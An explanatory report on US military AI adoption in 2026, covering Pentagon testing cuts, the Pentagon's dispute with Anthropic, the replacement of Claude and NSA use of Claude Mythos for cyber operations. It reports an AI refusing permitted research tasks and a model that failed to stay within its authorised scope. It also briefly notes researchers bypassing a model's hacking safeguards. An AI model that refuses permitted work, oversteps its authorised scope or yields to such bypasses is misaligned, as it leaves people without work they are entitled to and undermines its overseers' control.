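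The percentage depends on the starting point. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defence official who said the office had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. But a table of posts by unit in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to only 89.

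| Starting point | After the order | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 94 civilian and military staff | 45 | 52% |
| 89 civilian posts, by unit | 30 | 66% |
| 106 filled civilian posts | 30 | 72% |
| 126 authorised civilian posts | 30 | 76% |

The often-quoted 74 percent, from a letter by Senator Warren's office (2026), fits the larger counts of civilian posts. None of these rows includes contractors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* estimates that 100 to 200 contractors also had to leave, so the office lost more people than the staff figures show. GAO's table shows that the office later regained some civilian posts, with 45 authorised in January 2026, 50 percent more than in June 2025.

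Hegseth argued that the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, some of it in fields they did not know. The staff also lost access to central test data for about two months. The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173, partly because some programmes had ended or merged. The office missed Congress's deadline for a report on the effects and had not submitted it by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

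The office mainly oversees weapons, so the cuts are only indirect evidence of how well the Pentagon tests chatbots and similar models. Kane and Chaudhry write that a smaller unit, the Responsible AI Office, has taken on that work but has also lost staff. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee military AI. By August 2026, all three deadlines had passed and the Pentagon had set up none of them. It relies mostly on tests by the companies that sell the models.

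In *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Kane and Chaudhry describe Memorandum 11 as a shift from prioritizing caution to prioritizing speed. In it, Trump ordered "rigorous" testing and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until 3 October to submit standard testing methods. Kane and Chaudhry object that he neither named an office to ensure that models are reliable nor provided money for the work. The memorandum names who must write the methods, but it doesn't require a model to pass any particular test before an agency deploys it.

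### Trading speed for testing

Hegseth states in his strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what its users intend. If testing starts only when a model is released, a six-month evaluation would use up almost all of a seven-month technical lead, unless the rival were also slow.

Kane and Chaudhry reply that untested models spread more slowly in the end, because operators avoid tools they do not trust. One example is the warship captain who put off an AI update while fighting the Houthis. People can also trust a fluent answer too much. On one benchmark that Kane and Chaudhry cite, frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those results are weak evidence about military tasks, but the wide range is a reason to test each model on the job it will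 do.

Their main historical example supports only part of the argument. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The Patriot crews had learned to trust a largely automatic system and could not question it when its assumptions failed. But the Patriot had already been tested for decades, so more equipment tests alone might not have saved the aircraft. The crews needed practice in recognising when the system was wrong, which is hard to provide for software that changes every few months.

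Kane and Chaudhry propose giving models that change often provisional security approval by default, then monitoring them continuously. Models would still have to pass a separate capability evaluation, in which independent centres would run the same tests on each new version and compare its results with those of human analysts. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but the proposal would remove much of the delay that Hegseth complains about. Reusing the same tests should also take less time per model than a fresh evaluation. If companies gave the testers early access, much of the work could happen before the 30 days began.

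Kreps suggests saving time after deployment by acting directly on the software's high-confidence identifications while people review the doubtful ones. This works only if the high-confidence identifications are usually right, which someone has to test.

How much testing a model needs also depends on its use. Thirty days may be plenty for a chatbot that helps with travel forms, where a person can easily correct a mistake. Kane and Chaudhry would keep a model out of any targeting team, however quickly it had passed its security review, until tests against human analysts had shown it to be accurate.

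## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Fast approval of a model is useful only if its developer agrees to supply it. Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model authorised for the Pentagon's classified work, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon then decided to replace Claude because Anthropic would not let the military use it for every lawful purpose. Replacing it took just over seven months, about as long as the average American lead over China.

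### Two refusals

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts the dispute in detail. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get clearance for top-secret projects, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the military permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

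In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had a different reason for each refusal. He argued that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI can do with data about Americans, so a use could be lawful and still amount to mass surveillance. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without supervision.

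On 9 January 2026, in the strategy that set the 30-day target, Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier by telling the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would bar its products from covered defence work. He said it might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

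President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American forces used Claude in the war.

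Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote to Amodei about the latest contract language and said "I think we are very close here". They never reached an agreement, and the Pentagon began to remove a model that its forces were using in combat.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled in its favour under one law. On 8 April a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation made under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel thought a financial loss to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of the Pentagon's AI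 purchases during a war.

The final rulings split the same way. On 27 August Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but it backed away from this in court, where Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the government had it.

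On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the 2018 law behind it covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the majority could rely on the fact that Anthropic's way of training Claude could limit what the military did with it, without finding Anthropic hostile. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the court relied partly on a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

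The refusals are weak evidence about military operations. Lin's order describes what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the national security version. Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the majority's general concern was reasonable, because training can make a model refuse tasks that the contract allows. Testing before deployment would catch some of these refusals, but probably not all.

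Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

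For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts, while Lin's injunction blocks the broader measures. The litigation began on 9 March and has lasted longer than the average American lead. It did not stop the Pentagon from replacing Claude, because the D.C. Circuit left one designation in force throughout.

### Seven months to replace Claude

Finding another supplier was the quick part. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement on 27 February. The Pentagon's agreements with seven other companies for its classified networks followed on 1 May. Moving the work took much longer:

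| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| Trump and Hegseth order the phase-out, and OpenAI announces a deal | 27 February | 0 |
| Pentagon announces agreements with seven companies | 1 May | 63 |
| Hegseth's six-month limit runs out | 27 August | 181 |
| Michael says about 90 percent of classified work has moved | 10 September | 195 |
| Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products | 5 October | 220 |

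The last date comes from the Pentagon, whose officials and users disagree about what happened before then. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying in September that the work on Maven had moved "months ago". But *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* (MyJoyOnline) reports that several people told the BBC that staff were still using Claude in late September, including for operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if Palantir had switched Maven's main functions while some users kept Claude for other work.

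Even the October statement may not describe a complete break. On 20 November an interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he ruled out "war activities", supply-chain work and the uses that Anthropic had refused, but did not deny all use.

Claude was hard to remove because people had built so much around it. Maven used prompts and automated workflows that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Air Force Times reported that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Some staff delayed the change because they were still using Claude to create new workflows. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such models are "not just plug and play". According to the aggregator Circlo, some estimates in March put the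 transition at 12 to 18 months, so the Pentagon may have moved faster than its own specialists expected.

Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said that the switch from Claude had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Neither is a neutral judge of the substitutes, since Michael had led the break with Anthropic and Palantir has Maven contracts potentially worth more than $1 billion.

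One official told Vincent that work requiring four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the government's setup, which did not allow staff to build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the difference doesn't show that Claude is a better model. Nobody has published a test of the old and new models on the same military tasks.

American forces kept using Claude during the seven months it took to replace it, so they always had a frontier model. The switch set them back mainly by diverting engineers, who had to rebuild what the military already had instead of connecting newer models or finding new uses for them. If each change of supplier took this long, the Pentagon would spend all of a typical lead getting back to where it started. The next change should be quicker, because several rival products are now on the classified networks.

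Replacing Claude would have been far more damaging if Anthropic could have switched it off. Anthropic could not, so a government in such a dispute can in practice keep running the model it has, but it risks losing access to the next one. A new model takes first place on Epoch AI's index about every seven weeks.

### What the government can force a company to do

The government used some of its powers against Anthropic and only threatened others. None of those it used could make the company supply a model on the government's terms:

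| Power | What happened | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Hegseth required "any lawful use" from January 2026 | A supplier can refuse to sign |
| Order to all agencies to stop using Anthropic | Used in February, and Lin ruled against it in August | Takes the product away from the government too |
| Designation under the older law | Used in March, and Lin set it aside | Requires a risk of sabotage by an adversary |
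| Designation under the 2018 law | Used in March, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it | Excludes a product but cannot obtain one |
| Defense Production Act | Threatened in February, never used | Courts have not tested it on a dispute like this |
| Memorandum 11's clause on suppliers that restrict use | Issued in June, after the designation | Ends contracts and allows exceptions |
| Taking control of a laboratory | Only discussed | Probably needs authority from Congress |

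The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to real compulsion, because it lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them first. It is unclear whether the president could also use it to remove limits from a contract or make a company retrain a model. Lin thought Hegseth's threat to use the act undermined the designation, because Hegseth had proposed to treat Anthropic as both essential to national security and a danger to it.

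A designation can still pressure a company by driving away customers. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. It kept both restrictions anyway, and in November it went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, but a smaller supplier might have given in. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling may let agencies use the 2018 law against other domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs.

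### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon's case starts from democratic control. Congress and the president decide what the armed forces may do, and voters can remove them. If a supplier adds its own limits, unelected people decide part of how the country fights. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer makes the practical argument that commanders who depend on a model for a mission face uncertainty if its maker keeps control over lawful uses.

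Michael's main example was a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of their limits. If that is accurate, a commander with minutes to act could not have relied on getting an answer in time. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms, but if a firm limit has exceptions, someone has to grant them.

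Anthropic replied that it claimed no say over operations. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. On this view, a company may refuse to sell its product for a legal use if it knows the product is unreliable for that use. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that a dissatisfied government can just not buy the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

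The word "lawful" also gives less protection than it seems to, because laws can take years to catch up with a technology and the officials who want to use a model are often the first to interpret them. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and others supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. They argued that the company's position strengthens the American lead in AI, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026).

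The practical disagreement looks small, but someone still has to decide the doubtful cases. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Even if Anthropic and the Pentagon agree that a human must be involved, they could disagree about whether a review as brief as the reported 20 seconds in Gaza is enough.

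Michael described wider restrictions in November, saying Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. But Lin's order says only two restrictions were still in dispute, and American forces had already used Claude to rank targets in Iran. Michael's description may fit Anthropic's earlier or commercial terms better than its last offer.

OpenAI, one of the substitutes for Anthropic, also says its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Amodei had told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", so the wording may be weaker than Anthropic wanted. If those limits do bind the Pentagon, switching suppliers gained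 it little freedom in the two areas it had disputed with Anthropic.

Both sides accept that the Pentagon may buy from someone else, and Lin said so in her ruling. The Pentagon therefore had a good case for replacing Anthropic, whose terms it rejected, but a much weaker one for treating the company as a possible saboteur, especially while the two were still negotiating.

### Models that companies hold back

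A company can also keep a model from the government without any dispute. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

A model that a company holds back still counts towards the American technical lead, but the adoption lag grows until an agency can use it. With a seven-month lead, forces that could adopt a model in one month would have it for six months of that lead. If the company held the model back for three months, they would have it for only three.

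Anthropic has chosen a shorter delay. On 30 November Amodei announced that each new model would get six more weeks of work on its safety and values before the main stage of training. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that Anthropic puts its lead over Chinese developers at six to 12 months, so six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The policy runs until January, when the company will decide whether to extend it.

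How much the lead shrinks depends on how Anthropic schedules its work. If it develops several models at once, they all arrive six weeks late and the lead shrinks by six weeks in total. If each model has to wait for the one before, the delays add up, and the fourth model would arrive almost six months late. Chinese companies that learn from Anthropic's releases would also have to wait longer for them, which would offset part of the loss.

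A government may still get access to a model that its developer withholds from the public. In April Anthropic offered Mythos to selected partners for cyber defence, and the National Security Agency was reportedly using it while Anthropic was fighting its designation. OpenAI could give the government early access to GPT-6.1 Astra in the same way. But a model that goes beyond its instructions would be poorly suited to a classified network, and an agency that overrode the company's decision to withhold it would take on the risk that had worried the model's developers.

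### More suppliers, or state control

Michael said it had been a mistake to depend on one model, whoever made it. A government that buys from several companies is much less exposed to any one of them. OpenAI's deal on the day of the break shows how quickly another company can offer a replacement. For common tasks such as summarising documents, buying from several companies is a good answer to the worry about dependence.

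Having a choice of suppliers helps less when only one company has the capability. The administration continued to discuss Mythos with Anthropic after designating it a supply-chain risk, and in May Michael called the model "a separate national security moment". An agency that refused to deal with Anthropic would have lost part of the lead it wanted to use while waiting for a competitor to catch up. A choice of suppliers also helps little if they all refuse the same use or slow down together.

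Keeping alternative models ready also takes work, because each needs its own security approval and a workflow designed for one may fail on another. The Pentagon could build its systems so that any model can be swapped out, and test substitutes before it needs them. That would make the next replacement faster, but it would take up engineers and computing power, which the Pentagon is already short of.

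The government could respond more drastically by taking control of a laboratory, as some proposals for a state-run AI project would allow. It could then run unreleased models and overrule executives who refused to allow particular uses. It would still need the researchers, who could resign and take their knowledge with them.

The courts might also overturn the seizure of an AI laboratory. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them without Congress. A president who seized a laboratory without a new law could lose control of it just as quickly, before the armed forces had adopted its next model.

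## Claude Mythos and the National Security Agency

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and computer networks, was reportedly using it within 12 days. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was then trying to remove Anthropic's products. In June, parts of the agency lost access to a newer version because of export controls aimed at foreigners. There is no public evidence of what the NSA gained from either version.

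### A lead of about three weeks

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, which lets defenders find and fix flaws first. The best independent measurement of the model's cyber capabilities comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models on a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up over earlier frontier models.

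OpenAI caught up within weeks. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, the institute published results showing that GPT-5.5 finished the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent on a separate set of expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's previous model, scored 52.4 percent. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

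In May the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the test in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview's first result. By then, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck. If two equally good models finished 9 of 20 attempts between them, the split would be at least as uneven as 6 to 3 more than a third of the time. Both models did something no earlier model had done, but the test doesn't establish which was better.

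The 23 days are also only a rough measure of the technical lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI each finished their models some time before the public heard about them, and neither completion date is public.

The institute sees hacking skill as a by-product of general progress in programming and working without supervision, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A rival therefore doesn't need a separate hacking programme to catch up. In February the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both new models then beat that trend.

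OpenAI's success did little harm to the American government, which could buy from either company. GPT-5.5 was already generally available, as Willison (2026) pointed out. This mattered more because foreign agencies could try to use it too, although its safeguards should block much of what they would want. Chinese open-weight models still trailed on cyber tasks.

The tests also provide little evidence about attacks on well-protected targets. The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. An agency trying to enter a Chinese ministry's network would face active defenders. No model had yet completed a separate simulation of an industrial control system.

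Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the common sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many benchmarks and was released without causing a catastrophe. This is a reasonable answer to predictions of immediate disaster, but it is much weaker evidence about the NSA, which employs expert hackers and would want a version with fewer safeguards than the public gets.

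### Twelve days for the NSA, months for other agencies

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported the NSA's use of Mythos Preview on 19 April, citing two unnamed sources. One said other parts of the Pentagon were also using it. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). Axios did not know what the NSA was doing with the model, but most organisations that had it were searching their own networks for flaws.

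If the report is right, the NSA started quickly because it had little to prepare. American intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and an official told Axios that all of them used Anthropic's products (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). The NSA's specialists already looked for software flaws every day, so they could give the model a job they understood and check its answers without waiting for new doctrine or equipment.

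Civilian agencies waited much longer. Axios reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend the government's civilian networks, did not have Mythos in late April, even though Anthropic had briefed the agency. The White House was then drafting guidance to let agencies use the model despite the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

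In June, officials were still complaining that they had no clear instructions. Nextgov/FCW's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) cites five unnamed people, who blamed the Office of the National Cyber Director, the part of the White House that coordinates cyber policy. One described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic. Another cautioned that access alone would not solve much, because agencies would still have to confirm each flaw and decide how to respond.

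These agencies wanted the same model as the NSA, so the technology cannot explain why they waited months while the NSA may have waited days. They lacked permission, and some also lacked the staff to act on what the model would find.

Computing power was another constraint. In April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. Officials mainly cited security, but some also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone without hampering the government's own use, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*.

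### Reports of offensive use

In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency to adapt the model and guide its use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. The supply to the NSA was exempt from the Pentagon's ban, and Anthropic's terms already allowed offensive cyber operations.

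A person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. TechSpot wrote in its account of the report that it was unclear whether the NSA had used the model in any live operation or whether the engineers had helped with one. Small Wars Journal also called the model's use in offensive missions unconfirmed. The agency declined to confirm or deny the story, and Anthropic did not comment.

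"Offensive" here could mean that the NSA searched foreign software for flaws, prepared tools for later or entered a network. Only entering a network would end the adoption lag. If the NSA had done that by the time of the report, the lag was at most about two months from the announcement. If it had only been testing the model, nobody outside the agency knows how long the lag was.

The clearest reported result comes from defensive use. Mythos found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours when intelligence agencies ran it against their own networks (red-teaming), according to an Associated Press report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*. The report relies on one unnamed official, who did not say that the model had exploited the weaknesses that quickly.

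Senator Mark Warner's more dramatic account had already spread. He said the head of the NSA had described Mythos as getting into nearly all of the country's classified systems within hours. An official later told The Economist's defence editor that he had misunderstood. Even if Warner's account was right, Mythos would have broken into networks whose owners had invited the test, which is easier than breaking into a foreign government's systems unnoticed.

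### How export controls reached the NSA

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to stop exporting both. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

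Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern.

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Semafor's *Exclusive / US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes a separate worry that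 Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

Some people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, wrote on X that he could not tell whether the motive was punishment or extreme caution about security. The suspicion was understandable, because GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could do the same things, faced no such controls. But officials met Anthropic almost daily and lifted the controls within three weeks, and OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners approved by the government. Security therefore looks like the more likely motive. The order's legal basis was still doubtful, because the Commerce Department had never used this power before and experts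 told Reuters that export rules do not cover remote access to a model.

Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites two unnamed people who said the export controls had also affected the NSA. Some of the agency's analysts learned they would lose Mythos 5, though the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. The official who corrected Warner's story said the NSA's red teams had lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing.

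The NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of the same order that led to the suspension of Fable 5. None of the reports suggests that Lutnick meant to restrict the agency. He tried to keep the model from foreigners, and Anthropic responded by shutting down the service, which some of the government's own analysts were using.

The analysts were probably using a service that Anthropic controlled rather than a copy on the NSA's own network. Judging by Lin's findings in the Pentagon case, Anthropic could not have switched off such a copy, though the NSA might still have stopped using it for legal reasons.

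On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, use Mythos 5 again. Neither Semafor nor Anthropic names the NSA among them, so it is unclear when the affected analysts got the model back. The evidence for the main events also varies in quality:

| Date in 2026 | Days since announcement | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Public statement |
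| 19 April | 12 | First report that the NSA is using it | Two unnamed sources |
| Early June | About 60 | Report of offensive use | Unnamed sources, and the NSA would not confirm or deny it |
| 12 June | 66 | Commerce Department restricts Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Official letter and public statement |
| 24 June | 78 | Report that parts of the NSA have lost Mythos 5 | Two unnamed sources |
| 26 June | 80 | More than 100 American institutions may use Mythos 5 again | Official letter |
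| 30 June | 84 | Commerce Department lifts the controls | Public statement |

### Who has to approve a cyber attack

Having the model does not authorize the NSA to use it in attacks. American law and policy distinguish between breaking into a foreign network to copy information and breaking in to damage or disrupt it, even when the first steps are identical.

The NSA has standing authority to collect foreign intelligence, mainly under an executive order that President Reagan issued in 1981. Senior officials set its priorities, and surveillance laws limit what it may collect, especially about Americans. Within those limits, the agency does not normally need the president's approval for each foreign network it enters. It can therefore use a new model for work it is already authorized to do without a new decision by any politician.

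Disruption is mainly the job of US Cyber Command, a military command that shares its leader and headquarters with the NSA. President Obama signed a directive in 2012, later leaked by Edward Snowden, that required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have "significant consequences", including deaths, serious damage and retaliation against the United States. In 2018 President Trump replaced it with a classified memorandum that reportedly lets the president delegate more decisions to the secretary of defence. That shortened the process, but a senior leader still has to authorise the operation, either directly or by setting limits in advance.

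For covert action, in which the government tries to influence events abroad while hiding its role, the president must normally also sign a written finding and inform Congress. In 2018 Congress clarified that many secret military cyber operations are not covert action, so they can skip these steps, but the Pentagon must report sensitive ones to Congress within 48 hours.

Collection is easier to approve than disruption, partly because governments expect one another to spy. Stealing documents may cause a diplomatic row, but it leaves the target's power stations and hospitals running. Disruption can hurt civilians, spread to computers nobody meant to attack, or provoke a military response. It also tends to reveal the break-in, so the attacker may lose a valuable source of intelligence. Officials have to weigh that loss before approving an attack.

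The distinction is less clear to the victim. An intruder who is copying files could later use the same access to damage the network, and the victim cannot know whether the intruder plans to. A government that finds foreign spies in its military networks during a crisis might assume an attack is coming.

The difference in authorisation affects how useful a short lead is. Mythos could shorten an entire espionage operation if finding a way in was the slow part. It would do little to shorten the legal review, planning and political approval for a disruptive operation. Disruption may also take longer to achieve its aim. Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's nuclear programme, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and later expanded its enrichment.

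### Why a break-in can outlast the lead

An intruder may need much less of an advantage to stay in a network than to get into it. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some critical infrastructure in the United States for at least five years. If the NSA used a few months with Mythos to enter networks it could not otherwise reach, it might still be collecting intelligence from some of them long after Chinese laboratories had an equally capable model.

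Even if the target soon found the intruder, it could not take back what the NSA had already copied, and military plans or a weapon design could stay useful for years. A fielded lead in espionage therefore only has to last long enough to get in and copy something valuable, whereas an army trying to wear down an opponent usually has to keep its advantage throughout.

Patching limits this benefit. Attackers can no longer use a software flaw once the manufacturer releases a fix and the target installs it. In the past this could take a long time. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated in 2017 that secret flaws and the tools that exploit them lasted almost seven years on average.

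Mythos may shorten that lifetime, because defenders can use it to search the same software. TechSpot reports that Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. The NSA may have known about some of them and wanted to use them. Anthropic gave Mythos to defenders at the same time as the NSA, which may have made it less useful to the agency for spying on anyone who uses the same commercial products. Flaws in software that only a foreign military uses would be less affected, though the NSA would first have to obtain a copy of the software to examine.

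The government faces a similar choice about the flaws it finds. Through an existing process, agencies decide together whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw for intelligence work. If several models can find the same flaw within weeks, keeping it secret becomes less attractive, because a foreign agency could soon use it against American networks.

Flaws that are found quickly may still be fixed slowly. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw that the NSA had reportedly exploited for years. Two months later the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had not installed the patch. With thousands of new flaws to fix at once, many organisations will be slow to fix them all, and the NSA could keep using some old flaws for a while.

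A patch also may not remove an intruder who is already inside and has another way back in. The defender would have to detect the intruder, and an equally good model could help it do so. It is hard to predict whether intruders' continued access or defenders' improved detection will matter more, because successful spies do not disclose how long they had access and many victims never discover the intrusion.

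### Whether the adoption lag disappeared

On an optimistic reading, there is almost no adoption lag in cyber operations. The NSA apparently began using Mythos Preview within 12 days, without building anything or changing how it worked. Such a short delay would use up little of a seven-month lead over China.

The opposite reading is that politics interrupted access even under these favourable conditions. The Pentagon had banned the supplier before the model appeared. Civilian agencies that wanted to use Mythos for defence went without clear instructions for two months, almost a third of a seven-month lead. An order about foreigners cut off some NSA analysts' access within days of the new version's release.

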